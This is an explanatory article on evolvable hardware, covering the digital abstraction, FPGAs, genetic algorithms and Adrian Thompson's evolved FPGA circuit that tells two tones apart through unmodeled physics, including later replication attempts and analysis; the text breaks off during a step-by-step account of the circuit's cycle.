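# Evolvable hardware and evolved circuits that exploit unmodeled physics

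## How circuits are designed, and how evolution designs them instead

In evolvable hardware, an evolutionary algorithm finds the design or configuration of an electronic circuit, or sometimes of another physical device. A person specifies what the device should do and writes a formula for scoring candidate designs. A program generates candidates, scores them, keeps the better ones and varies those, often for thousands of rounds. The field dates from the early 1990s and has produced an antenna that NASA flew on its ST5 mission and a circuit that tells two audio tones apart without a clock.

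Some of these devices turned out to work through physical effects that engineers normally try to keep out of a circuit.

### How engineers keep a circuit manageable

Every piece of metal and silicon on a chip affects its neighbors a little. To account for all these effects, an engineer would need a set of coupled differential equations covering every piece at once, which is impractical for all but the smallest circuits. Adrian Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, explains that engineers instead break the system into parts small enough to understand, and restrict how the parts can affect one another so that the interactions are understandable too. They then treat the finished assembly as a single part of a larger system and repeat the process. For example, they build adders from gates and use adders in processors, and at each level they can ignore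 most of the detail in the levels below.

The digital abstraction, which treats transistor circuits as if they had only the states 0 and 1, is the most successful case of this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* introduces it with an example of a system that fails. A voltage between 0 and 1 volt represents the brightness of a point in a picture, and the signal passes through a chain of blocks that each copy or invert it. An even number of inversions should reproduce the original picture, but the picture comes out blurred, and longer chains make it worse. Each block adds a small error, and because every voltage in the range is a valid brightness, later blocks can't distinguish the error from the signal.

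The solution is to use only two ranges of voltage, with a forbidden zone between them, and to hold outputs to a stricter standard than inputs. In the course's worked example, an inverter must put out at most 0.5 volts for a 0 and at least 3.5 volts for a 1, but it must accept anything up to 1 volt as a 0 and anything from 3 volts as a 1. The wire between two gates can therefore pick up half a volt of noise without causing an error. As the input rises from 1 volt to 3, the output has to fall by at least 3 volts, so somewhere in that range the gate must amplify, producing a larger change at the output than at the input. A logic gate is thus a high-gain analog amplifier, made of a few transistors, that designers keep at one extreme or the other. In exchange, they can describe it with a Boolean function instead of a differential equation, a comparison Even and Medina draw in *Digital Logic Design*.

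The abstraction also needs rules about time. A gate takes a few nanoseconds to settle after its inputs change, and until then its output can be anything. If signals only flow forward, the designer can wait for every gate to settle. With a feedback loop, waiting may not be enough, because a gate's output can change its own input. Designers still need loops for memory. Two inverters in a ring, for example, hold a 0 or a 1 as long as the power stays on. But if a loop also contains logic and is left open too long, the stored value starts changing repeatedly as signals travel around it.

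MIT OpenCourseWare compares the problem to a toll booth whose single gate must stay open long enough for exactly one car. Two gates that never open together solve it. In a circuit the pair of gates is a register, a one-bit store, and a clock signal works them. The clock must tick slowly enough for the slowest path to finish:

$$t_{\text{clock}} \ge t_{\text{register}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}}$$

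The terms on the right are the delay of the sending register, the delay of the logic after it, and the time the signal must hold steady before the receiving register stores it. If this inequality holds, along with a matching one that ensures signals don't change too soon, the designer can ignore what the voltages do between ticks. Some digital circuits have no global clock and instead coordinate neighboring parts locally for the same purpose.

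This approach has drawbacks. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argue in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that a circuit must suppress any behavior the designer's model leaves out, or the model will no longer describe the circuit accurately. Digital circuits also tend to need more components than analog ones for the same computation, according to Gordon and Bentley in *On Evolvable Hardware*.

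Much of what the designer suppresses consists of parasitic effects, which are unintended electrical properties. Two wires that run side by side form a small capacitor, so a voltage change on one slightly changes the voltage on the other. Supply wires have resistance, so the voltage available nearby dips when one part of a chip draws current. These effects vary with temperature and from one chip to the next. Engineers understand them and can estimate their size well enough to set the noise margins. "Unmodeled physics" is a looser term because what it covers depends on the model. For example, a logic diagram leaves out stray capacitance, but an analog simulation can include it.

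### Chips that take their circuit from memory

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuit the user configures after manufacture. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes the most common layout as a grid of logic blocks, with routing channels between them and input and output cells for outside signals. Each block typically holds a lookup table and a flip-flop, which is a clocked register. A lookup table with *n* inputs stores 2^*n* bits, one output for each combination of inputs, so it can implement any Boolean function of those inputs.

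A file called the bitstream configures the chip. According to *ARIANNA* (2025), each bit sets a piece of the hardware, such as a routing connection or an entry in a lookup table. Loading a bitstream therefore changes which components are connected and produces a different physical circuit, unlike loading a program into a processor.

Design software normally produces only bitstreams that follow the digital rules, but the chip itself doesn't enforce them. An arbitrary bitstream may well wire gates into loops with no clock. The gates are physically amplifiers, and in such loops they need not behave digitally. Thompson chose the Xilinx XC6216, whose internal connections all run in one direction, so no configuration can join two outputs and damage the chip. This let him load random bits safely and observe the results.

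### One round of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is the usual way to search such strings. It keeps a population of candidates, each encoded as a genotype, and repeatedly scores, selects, recombines and mutates them.

A single lookup table with three inputs stores eight bits, so an eight-bit genotype describes it completely. Suppose we want a circuit that outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. With the input combinations listed in order from 000 to 111, the correct genotype is 00010111. The algorithm is given only a fitness function, not this string. The function tries all eight input combinations on a candidate and counts the correct outputs. A random starting population of four might score as follows.

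| Candidate | Genotype | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 00110110 | 6 |
| B | 10010011 | 6 |
| C | 11000101 | 4 |
| D | 01101000 | 1 |

Selection makes high-scoring strings more likely to become parents. Suppose it picks A and B. Recombination cuts both strings at the same place, here after the second bit, and swaps the ends. A's 00 joined to B's 010011 gives 00010011, which gets seven outputs right. The opposite pairing gives 10110110, which gets five. One child is better than both parents and the other is worse, so after the next round of scoring the better one is more likely to become a parent.

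Mutation then flips each bit with a probability of, say, one in eight. The better child becomes perfect only if its sixth bit flips and no other does, which happens about one time in twenty. About a third of the time it stays unchanged, and most of the other outcomes leave it equally good or worse, so many versions of the algorithm also copy the best candidate into the next generation unchanged. The children replace their parents and the cycle starts again.

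Searching 256 strings doesn't require evolution, but real genotypes run to hundreds or thousands of bits. In the toy example, as in real ones, the score depends only on what a circuit does, not how it does it, a point Gordon and Bentley stress. A candidate that gets the right output by a route no engineer would accept scores as well as a tidy one.

The toy example is also misleading because its test covers every case. A circuit with 80 inputs has 2^80 input combinations, and Gordon and Bentley point out that testing them at a million a second would take longer than the universe has existed. Differences in temperature, supply voltage and individual chips multiply the cases further. Selection acts only on how a circuit performs under the conditions tested.

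### Where the candidates run, and what they may contain

Intrinsic evolution scores each candidate circuit by running it on real hardware, while extrinsic evolution scores it in a simulator. Separately, constrained evolution keeps the search within rules that human designers follow, such as using a clock, dividing the circuit into modules or avoiding feedback, while unconstrained evolution drops those rules. All four combinations exist, though people often confuse the two distinctions because researchers who want unusual circuits tend to use real hardware.

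Early work at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, was extrinsic and constrained. The target chip wore out after roughly ten thousand rewrites, far too few for an evolutionary run, so Tetsuya Higuchi's group scored candidates in a logic simulator. They also prohibited feedback loops, so the final output could not depend on the exact delay of each gate, and a circuit that worked in the simulator would work on the chip. *SPECS* (2026), a genetic algorithm for analog circuits, is also extrinsic and constrained, because it scores designs by simulation and restricts wiring to keep every candidate valid.

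*Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024) shows how constrained intrinsic evolution can be. Its genetic algorithm runs on an FPGA and scores its 125 candidates in hardware, but each genotype is only 40 bits, which encode the four parameters of a pulse-shaping filter whose structure people had already designed. Evolution can change those parameters but not the structure, so it cannot produce an unclocked network of gates.

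The reverse case is a simulation that Thompson and colleagues ran before the tone experiment. They evolved a network of simulated logic gates, with no clock and no limit on feedback, to oscillate far more slowly than the gates switch. The search succeeded, and the resulting network had no significant modules. Evolution was unconstrained, but the circuit could not have used any physics that the simulator lacked. The tone circuit was both intrinsic and unconstrained, as were the unclocked FPGA circuits that Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter later evolved in an attempt to reproduce such experiments.

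Evolution can also be unconstrained to different degrees. Gordon and Bentley distinguish rules built into the encoding, which every candidate must follow, from preferences expressed through the scoring, which only make some candidates more likely to be selected. For instance, an experimenter can supply a clock signal and let selection determine whether the circuit uses it.

### Origins

The idea of getting more out of components by letting them interact freely is older than the field. Thompson traces it to Grey Walter's "tortoises" of 1949, small robots that produced surprisingly varied behavior from a few valves and relays. Carver Mead later built analog chips, including a silicon retina, around what transistors do naturally, rather than taking the usual approach of picking a function and forcing the silicon to implement it. Walter and Mead designed their devices by hand. The proposal to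 let evolution design circuits came when reconfigurable chips reached the market. In *EVOLVABLE HARDWARE Genetic Programming of a Darwin Machine*, Hugo de Garis (1993) argued that FPGAs and similar chips would make it possible, within a year or two, to build machines that could evolve. He wanted to use them for artificial nervous systems with thousands of evolved modules. De Garis also coined the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", and in the same years he worked with Higuchi, whose laboratory carried out much of the early constrained work.

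### Three properties that people confuse

A device can use unmodeled physics, lack a design rationale, or be fragile, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. Accounts of evolved circuits tend to conflate them.

Evolved designs have no design rationale, meaning that nobody chose their parts for a reason, so no designer can explain what each part is for. This is true even of simple circuits that engineers can understand by inspecting them. Julian Miller and colleagues evolved small adders in simulation from ordinary logic gates, without using any unusual physics. When they inspected the results, they found the familiar ripple principle, in which each digit passes a carry to the next, although nobody had put it there. Thompson and Paul Layzell evolved a circuit that is harder to understand, on FPGAs with a 6 MHz clock signal available. Its internal signals were full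 of brief transients of a kind that human designers avoid, but a digital simulation reproduced its behavior exactly, so it stayed within the digital model.

Fragility means failure when conditions change within the operating envelope, the range of temperatures, supply voltages, chips and surroundings in which the circuit has to work. It doesn't require unmodeled physics. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza's group evolved many analog circuits in a simulator but could not build them, because the circuits relied on physics that existed only in the simulator, such as extremely high currents that real components can't handle. A design with a good rationale can also be fragile, for example if its clock runs too fast for its logic.

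Using unmodeled physics does not by itself make a device fragile. The device becomes fragile when the effect it relies on varies in ways that the tests during evolution did not cover. If a circuit relies on a stray capacitance that hardly varies between chips or with temperature, it will work wherever it needs to, even if no model includes that capacitance. An engineer could even choose such an effect on purpose after measuring it and finding it steady, and the device would then have a rationale as well.

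## The FPGA circuit that told two tones apart

In 1995 Thompson, Inman Harvey and Philip Husbands, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit that steered a real robot. They describe the controller as an asynchronous circuit made of a small memory and a few flip-flops. It took echo pulses straight from two sonars, drove the two motors directly and kept the robot away from walls. It kept working even if a fault fixed any one bit of the memory at 0 or 1. A year later Thompson used the same approach to configure part of an FPGA, testing every candidate on the chip itself, which nobody had done before.

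### The chip and the task

The Xilinx XC6216 is a 64 by 64 array of cells, each connected to its neighbors to the north, east, south and west. Each cell has a function unit that takes inputs from any of these neighbors. The unit can compute any Boolean function of two inputs, or use a third input to choose which of two signals to pass on. On each side, the cell outputs either the function unit's result or a signal that arrived on one of the other three sides, so it can pass a signal straight through while sending its own result in another direction. The chip also has longer wires, but Thompson didn't use them.

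He restricted evolution to a 10 by 10 corner of the array, with one input and one output in fixed positions, and set all cells outside it to a constant. The genotype was the corner's 1,800 configuration bits, 18 per cell, read cell by cell along each row. Each of a cell's four outputs needs two bits to select one of four sources, which takes eight of the 18 bits. The other ten configure the function unit. The 1,800 bits allow about 10^542 possible genotypes.

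The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. The circuit should output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other, and it didn't matter which was which. Thompson meant this as a first step toward pattern recognition and signal processing, though he noted that such a circuit could decode binary data sent over a telephone line as two tones.

Thompson allowed the circuit neither a clock nor any component outside the chip. A clock would have made telling the tones apart trivial, because the circuit could have counted ticks between one change of the input and the next. A resistor and a capacitor would also have made it easy, because together they form a filter.

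### Why it looked impossible

Both tones switch the input between high and low. They differ only in how long the input stays at each level, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. To tell them apart, the circuit has to respond to elapsed time.

Without a clock, the obvious way to measure time is to delay the signal and compare it with itself. But each cell delays a signal by less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a chain through all 100 cells gives at most

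$$100 \times 5\ \text{ns} = 500\ \text{ns} = 0.5\ \mu\text{s}$$

This delay is a thousandth of the slower tone's half-period and a hundredth of the faster one's. A delayed copy of the input would match the input at least 99 percent of the time, whichever tone was playing. According to Thompson, many people thought the task was impossible.

The delay argument only covers circuits in which signals flow forward. In a loop, a signal can go around repeatedly, and a network of loops can change much more slowly than any single gate. Thompson and colleagues had already shown this with a simulated oscillator they evolved. Nobody knew whether a search could find a network of 100 real cells that was slow enough and also responded to the input in the right way.

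### Running the search

The genetic algorithm ran on an ordinary desktop PC. A single plug-in card held the FPGA, a tone generator and an analog integrator, which adds up a voltage over time. The settings were mostly conventional:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Population | 50, starting from random strings |
| Copied unchanged into the next generation | the single best |
| Selection | by rank; the best expects twice as many offspring as the median |
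| Crossover | at one point, with probability 0.7 |
| Mutation | 2.7 bit flips per genotype on average |
| Test | ten tones of half a second each |

The mutation rate works out at 0.15 percent per bit, and it leaves about one child in 15 with no flipped bits at all.

To score a candidate, the equipment first reset the chip so that nothing left over from the previous candidate could affect the result. It then loaded the 1,800 bits and played five bursts of each tone without gaps. The order was randomized each time, so a circuit could not score well by switching its output on a fixed schedule.

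Each test took five seconds, so testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations meant 250,000 tests, or about two weeks of playing tones. Thompson reports that the whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which he worked on a different project.

### The fitness function

Let $i_t$ be the integrator's reading for test tone $t$, $S_1$ the set of five 1 kHz tones and $S_{10}$ the set of five 10 kHz tones. Thompson scored each circuit as

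$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

$$k_1 = \frac{1}{30730.746}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{30527.973}$$

In words, the formula rewards a difference in average output voltage between the two tones. The absolute value means that either polarity will do.

A circuit that connects its output directly to its input is useless because it only copies each tone. Its output is high half the time for both tones, but the two sums didn't quite cancel because the integrator responded slightly differently to square waves of different frequencies. Thompson measured this effect and chose the constants to remove it. If the scaled reading for a copied tone is 1, the useless circuit scores (1/10)|5 − 5| = 0. A perfect circuit is high throughout one tone, which gives a reading of 2, and low throughout the other, which gives 0, so it scores (1/10)|10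 − 0| = 1. A circuit that stays high for one tone but copies the other scores (1/10)|10 − 5| = 0.5.

Thompson found that with both constants set to 1, the useless circuit became a local optimum that the search could not escape, even though it scored only about 0.3 percent as much as a perfect one. Rank selection helps explain why such a small bonus matters, because a circuit that is reliably slightly better than the rest gets as many offspring as one that is far ahead. Once copies of it fill the population, a variant has to beat its score before selection will favor it.

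Earlier attempts failed because Thompson only checked whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between logic 0 and logic 1. This is a natural measure for a digital chip, but it gives no credit to a circuit whose output moves slightly in the right direction without crossing the threshold. Scoring with the integrator rewards these small changes. Thompson thinks the scoring has to allow a path of very small improvements, and that finding such a score can itself be hard.

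### How the output changed

Thompson kept an oscilloscope attached to the output pin and photographed the trace of the best circuit at intervals.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 V | steady 5 V |
| 220 | copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high part | the same |
| 650 | mostly high, with occasional low pulses | copy of the input |
| 1100 | almost perfectly high | copy of the input |
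| 1400 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3500 | steady low | steady high |

No circuit in the starting population could do any part of the task. The best one ignored its input, and Thompson attributed its slightly positive score to noise. The scoring formula would also account for some of that score. Its two constants differ by 0.7 percent, so an output stuck at 5 volts earns about 0.7 percent of a perfect score.

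By generation 220 the best circuit basically copied its input, but with a ripple on the high part of the wave. The ripple was faster than the chip's maximum rate for logic transitions, and it pulled the voltage slightly below the normal high level. Pure copying scores nothing, so presumably the ripple, or something else too small to see on the screen, differed a little between the two tones, which let selection favor this circuit. A test based on the logic threshold would probably have missed that difference.

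At generation 1100 the circuit scored half marks, with an output that was high for one tone and copied the other. By generation 1400 the clean response to the 1 kHz tone had given way to a messy output that was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. An engineer would probably have kept the half that worked and tried to fix the rest, but the scoring formula measured only averages, so a clean output scored no higher than a messy one with the same average.

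The waveforms stayed messy for more than a thousand generations while the score improved. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer." He concluded that, with no design rules to hold them at 0 or 1, the gates were working as analog amplifiers rather than performing logic, and that the circuit was a continuous-time analog system on a digital chip.

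Between generations 1400 and 2800, the circuit's output also reversed polarity, from high for 1 kHz to high for 10 kHz. The reversal itself did not lower the score, because the fitness formula takes an absolute value. It presumably happened in a single step, since a gradual reversal would have had to pass through a circuit that treated both tones alike and scored close to zero.

At generation 3500 the traces looked perfect, but the output still had rare spikes that the photograph didn't catch. These disappeared around generation 4100. Thompson ran the search for about another thousand generations, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of generation 5000 as the final one. When the input changed from one tone to the other, the circuit's output switched cleanly between 5 volts and 0 volts with no visible delay. He later found that only 32 of the 100 cells contributed to this behavior.

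### Frequencies the circuit never met during evolution

The test tones were 1.042 kHz and 10.416 kHz, which were easier to generate than exactly 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Thompson then tried the finished circuit on square waves from 0.625 kHz to 31.25 kHz, with the chip at about 31°C, its usual temperature during the run. The output stayed at a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies it pulsed, spending more time at 0 as the frequency fell.

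The circuit thus sorts frequencies into high and low, with a band in between where its output is mixed. The fitness function did not require this, since a circuit that responded correctly at only the two test frequencies and erratically everywhere else would have scored just as well. Thompson suggests we might call the circuit's behavior generalization. The margins are moderate. The upper test tone is 2.3 times the frequency at which the output starts to pulse, and the lower one is about two-thirds of the frequency at which the output settles at 0. Heating or cooling the chip shifts the whole response and uses up those margins.

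### A population of near-copies

Harvey and Thompson (1996), in *Through the Labyrinth Evolution Finds a Way*, explain how a search that starts from 50 random strings can make progress in a space of 10^542 possible strings. They describe the search as the movement of a single, genetically similar population that drifts through neutral mutations, which leave fitness unchanged.

In the tone experiment, the population had already converged before fitness began to rise. Thompson tracked convergence by counting the bits that differed between pairs of genotypes, which average about 900 for random strings of this length. The result conflicts with the conventional picture of a genetic algorithm, in which the starting population is a coarse sample of the whole space, and selection and recombination then concentrate it on the most promising region. Mutation plays a minor part in that picture, so the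 search is over once all the members are alike and there is little left to recombine.

Harvey had developed a different framework, the Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithm, in which a converged population is the normal state of affairs. Mutation does most of the exploring, and the main practical question is how much of it to use. With too little, the population sits on the nearest local optimum. With too much, it loses the gains it has already made. Thompson and colleagues take an estimate of the limit from work on the evolution of molecules:

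$$m = \frac{\ln \sigma}{l}$$

Here $m$ is the highest tolerable mutation rate per bit, $l$ is the genotype's length, and $\sigma$ is how strongly selection favors the best member over the average of the rest. If the best member has twice the average number of offspring, $\sigma$ is about 2, and the limit is ln 2, or about 0.7 mutations per genotype, regardless of length.

Thompson used 2.7, nearly four times as many. This is consistent with the theory, because bits that have no effect don't count toward the length, and recombination also raises the recommended rate. In the final circuit, about half of the cells and wires had no path to the output. The algorithm also copied the best genotype unchanged each generation, so mutation could not destroy it. But the theory gives only a rough range, and Thompson found the exact figure partly by trial and error.

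Neutral mutations matter because they change what the next mutation can do. In a minimal example from Thompson and colleagues, two bits score 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. From 00, no single flip improves the score, but a flip to 01 leaves it unchanged, and one more flip reaches 11. On the FPGA, a cell whose output is not connected to anything can change its function any number of times without affecting fitness. If a later mutation connects that cell to the rest of the circuit, its current function begins to matter. With 1,800 bits, such neutral paths can be very long. A population can move along them at the same score and keep coming within one mutation of new circuits, so it is much harder to trap on a local optimum than a picture of hills and valleys suggests.

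Measurements show that the population converged first, which counts against the conventional account. The role of drift is harder to establish, because Thompson reports only one successful run of the tone experiment. From one run, we can't tell how often such a search succeeds, or whether it would have failed with fewer neutral mutations available.

### Attempts to repeat it

Repeating the experiment became difficult when Xilinx withdrew the XC6200 chips, because other manufacturers did not publish what each bit of their bitstreams did. Hackaday's *Yo Dawg, I Heard You Like FPGAs* (2019) describes one workaround, in which Cornell students built the functions of the Xilinx chip inside a modern Cyclone V FPGA. It isn't clear that they got a working discriminator, and a reader's comment under the article assumes that no design evolved. The workaround reproduces the logic of the old cells, but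 the electrical behavior is still that of the new chip.

Researchers gained a better option when hobbyists reverse-engineered the bitstream of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used the chip to evolve unclocked circuits again. It is a poor match for the XC6216. Each of its logic blocks has eight logic elements instead of one and needs 864 configuration bits instead of 18. The largest unbroken area of logic is 6 blocks by 16. The researchers limited each block to one active element and to signals from at most two of the eight surrounding blocks, and they turned off the ability to pass signals straight through.

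In runs of 100 generations with 50 circuits each, Whitley and colleagues evolved one circuit whose output voltage swings widely and another that produces pulses at a target rate. The second reached the maximum score, but its frequency later varied by as much as 100 Hz. Both tasks are easier than Thompson's. They were still working on a tone discriminator and expected each attempt to take far longer. The open-source software *BitstreamEvolution*, for which Whitley is the contact, has fitness functions for pulse counts and voltage variation, but its documentation lists none for telling tones apart. Whitley's 2024 dissertation, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry*, continues the subject.

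*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), from a group at Leipzig University, presents a tone discriminator evolved on an iCE40 by repeating Thompson's experiment. The group mapped the structure of the XC6200 onto the newer chip and then changed the bitstream directly, as Thompson had. This is good evidence that the result was not a quirk of one 1990s chip. It's weaker evidence about how Thompson's own circuit worked, because the mapping preserves the choices available to evolution but not the stray capacitances and delays of the original silicon, so the new circuit could solve the same task through quite different physics. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser variation in which experimenters evolved a discriminator for 100 Hz and 5 kHz in a material instead of an FPGA, though not every attempt worked.

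Much of the Leipzig group's effort went into speed. Thompson could load a new configuration in negligible time, but Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds per circuit. At that rate, loading 250,000 candidates would take ten days. Existing tools called external programs for every candidate, so the Leipzig group wrote a framework called CoBEA that edits the bitstream, communicates with the chip and measures the result in one program. It also sends the configuration to the FPGA without first writing it to flash memory. The group reports more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. If those approaches had loading times like those of Whitley and colleagues, loading 250,000 candidates would now take about two hours.

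A smaller bitstream also saves time. An iCE40 clears its configuration memory before loading, so the bitstream can leave out rows that contain only zeros. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan removed these rows and some redundant commands in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022). For one evolved design, which used 462 of the chip's 7,680 lookup tables, this shrank the bitstream by 80 percent and cut loading time almost in proportion. They estimate that this saves more than 11 hours over 250,000 reconfigurations.

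However fast the candidates load, Thompson's test still takes five seconds each, so testing 250,000 of them on a single chip takes two weeks. Thompson didn't know whether a shorter test would have worked. It would have let him run more generations, but the scores would have been noisier, and the noise could have hidden the small early improvements.

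## How far the tone circuit has been explained

Engineers usually explain a circuit by functional decomposition, which means dividing it into parts and saying what each part does. In a radio, for example, one stage selects the station and another amplifies the signal. This works because the stages affect each other mainly through these functions, so an amplifier with different internals but the same gain would work just as well. Engineered circuits nearly always have this property because engineers design in parts. An evolved circuit may have it too, but the evolutionary procedure does not ensure it.

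A model can also predict what a circuit will do without identifying the function of each part. Someone who only wants to use the circuit may be satisfied with knowing the limits on how it can fail. Thompson and Layzell, who published a detailed analysis of the tone circuit in 1999, were especially interested in failure over long periods. Such failures can come from heat, noise or aging, but also from the circuit's own dynamics, because even a simple feedback system can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to different behavior, perhaps permanently. A genetic algorithm could easily miss such a fault, since experimenters keep fitness tests as short as they can (Thompson's lasted five seconds).

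Observing the finished circuit perform its task reveals little about how it works, because any circuit that performed the task perfectly would produce the same output. To learn more, an analyst has to measure internal signals or test the circuit outside its normal operating conditions.

### Pruning and clamping

Thompson began his analysis by tracing every path through wires and function units to the output and removing everything else. He assumed that a function unit could respond to all its inputs, even where its Boolean function should ignore one, because nobody knew how these units behave in unclocked loops. About half of the circuit remained, with many feedback paths and no visible modules. He wasn't surprised by the lack of modules, because nothing in the encoding favored them.

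A cell can lie on a path to the output and still have no effect on it, so Thompson next looked for cells he could disable by clamping them, which means fixing a cell's function output at a constant 0 or 1. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and tested the circuit again. If the score dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, until it had clamped as many cells at once as it could.

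The tests were longer than those used during evolution, but some cells in the top-left corner had effects too small for even these tests to detect. The program would clamp these cells one after another, and the combined damage became noticeable. For these cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes for rare spikes that a new clamp might have caused. The size of the core therefore depends slightly on how small a fault is counted.

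Thompson ended up with 32 cells that he couldn't clamp. The fitness function didn't reward circuits for using few cells. Thompson suggests that the number was small because genetic algorithms like his can favor circuits that mutations tend not to harm, and mutations are less likely to harm a circuit that relies on fewer cells. According to *Evolving A Conscious Machine* (Taubes, 1998), he estimated that a human design without a clock would need 10 to 100 times as many logic elements. He was more careful in his own paper, where he wrote that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers."

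A few of the 32 cells had no path to the output and did not appear in the pruned diagram, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Clamping one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner only added some unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output responded to a new tone. But clamping the function unit of a cell at the bottom right badly degraded the circuit, even though no neighboring cell used that unit's result. Two working connections also passed through this cell.

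Thompson thought the unconnected cells probably affected their immediate neighbors, either through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Taubes adds a third possibility, an interaction through the silicon under the circuit.

None of this explained how the circuit measured time. In *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) reports Thompson's guess that the feedback loops produced altered and delayed copies of the input, which then interfered with the original. "But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works," Thompson added. He needed to measure the analog voltages inside the circuit, but the FPGA gave only digital access to them. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, Layzell (1998) gives the same problem as one reason for building a separate test platform, since test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA.

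### The tools for a second attempt

Thompson and Layzell thought that analyzing a circuit like this could be more like neuroscience than ordinary electronics. They collected methods that don't assume the circuit can be divided into parts with clear functions.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | an internal voltage as it changes | the probe, or the extra wiring to reach a pin, can disturb the circuit |
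| Unusual inputs, temperatures or supply voltages | behavior that normal operation hides | the cause may still be unclear |
| Power measurement | whether anything is switching, since a chip of this type draws more power when its voltages change | doesn't show where |
| Radio receiver | fast activity inside the chip | only a rough picture |
| Simulation | the effect of changing delays and other properties | leaves out any physics the model lacks |
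| Rebuilding from separate chips | internal signals that are easy to reach | the new hardware has different physics |
| Evolutionary ancestors and relatives | the mechanism before later refinements hid it | needs saved genotypes |

### What the circuit does during a pulse

They started by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate, knowing that this might be wrong. They tried this because the output only switched between low and high, even at frequencies between the two tones, which suggested that some of the circuit worked digitally.

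The resulting logic diagram has three parts, called A, B and C. Parts A and B contain several feedback loops with no clock to control them. Part C, which supplies the circuit's output, is a loop built around a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals.

It was immediately clear from the diagram what happens when the input goes high. An AND gate outputs 0 if any of its inputs is 0, and an OR gate outputs 1 if any of its inputs is 1, whatever the other inputs are. In this circuit a high input sets off a cascade of such fixed values, which breaks every loop in A and B. All the gates there reach constant values within 20 nanoseconds and hold them until the input goes low again.

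Part C can still store a value when B is static, because the multiplexer then selects a copy of its own output, delayed by about 9 nanoseconds and inverted an even number of times. The loop therefore maintains its current value, like the ring of two inverters that designers use as memory. It could oscillate for a while under some conditions, but it is most stable when holding one value. Since C drives the output pin, Thompson and Layzell could check whether the loop was oscillating by watching the output closely.

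They found that the output changes only when the input falls. The circuit also responds to a single pulse, although it was never tested on one during evolution. A short high pulse sends the output high, further short pulses leave it there, and one long pulse brings it back down. The length of the low periods doesn't matter, and 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side of a pulse is enough for the circuit to recognize it. After the pulse ends, the output may oscillate briefly, but it reaches the correct level within 200 nanoseconds.

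A pulse lasts 500 microseconds in the slower tone and 50 in the faster one. (The online text of the 1999 article misprints both as milliseconds.) Parts A and B go still after 20 nanoseconds, so they do nothing for more than 99.9 percent of even the shorter pulse. It is very strange, then, that the circuit responds according to the pulse's length as soon as the pulse ends.

Thompson's guess about interfering copies can't be right, because it requires signals that keep moving during the pulse, and there are none. A slowly changing network of loops, like the oscillator he had evolved in simulation, would also require them.

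### Checking that nothing moves

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and tested it in several ways. They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed many internal signals, one at a time, to an outside pin. This sometimes changed the circuit's behavior or stopped it working. But for each feedback loop they observed at least one signal while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and they saw no activity during a pulse.

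A glitch, a very brief pulse, might still have been circulating in a loop but been too short to show up at the pin. To check, the researchers designed a detector from two spare cells, essentially a flip-flop that a passing glitch would set. Any glitch strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds should have triggered it. When they tried it on the feedback loops, it detected nothing.

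Next they simulated the circuit, trying many values for the delays and parasitic capacitances. The simulated circuit also settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, but it never distinguished the two tones. A purely digital simulation would fail because, once its gates have settled, its state is the same after 50 microseconds as after 500, so its subsequent behavior must be the same too.

They also built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, because the FPGA makes its gates out of multiplexers, and matched the relative delays. This version had real transistors and stray effects of its own, but like the simulation, it didn't work and showed no activity during a pulse. The delays may not have matched closely enough, so this failure is inconclusive on its own. Together with the simulation, it suggests that the circuit depended on something specific to how the FPGA was built.

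### The clue from an ancestor

Thompson and Layzell then went back through the evolutionary run to find the first circuit that responded to the input frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then began a stable, long-lasting oscillation at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. The circuit's immediate predecessor also oscillated after a pulse, but always at the lower of the two frequencies.

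The two circuits have identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored. The circuit therefore first became sensitive to pulse length through a purely physical change, in wiring that should not have mattered. This also counted against circulating glitches as the explanation, because both circuits had the same feedback loops.

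Thompson and Layzell saw similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. They could now describe most of what happens in one cycle:

1. The input goes high. Parts A and B reach fixed values within 20 nanoseconds, and C holds the output steady.
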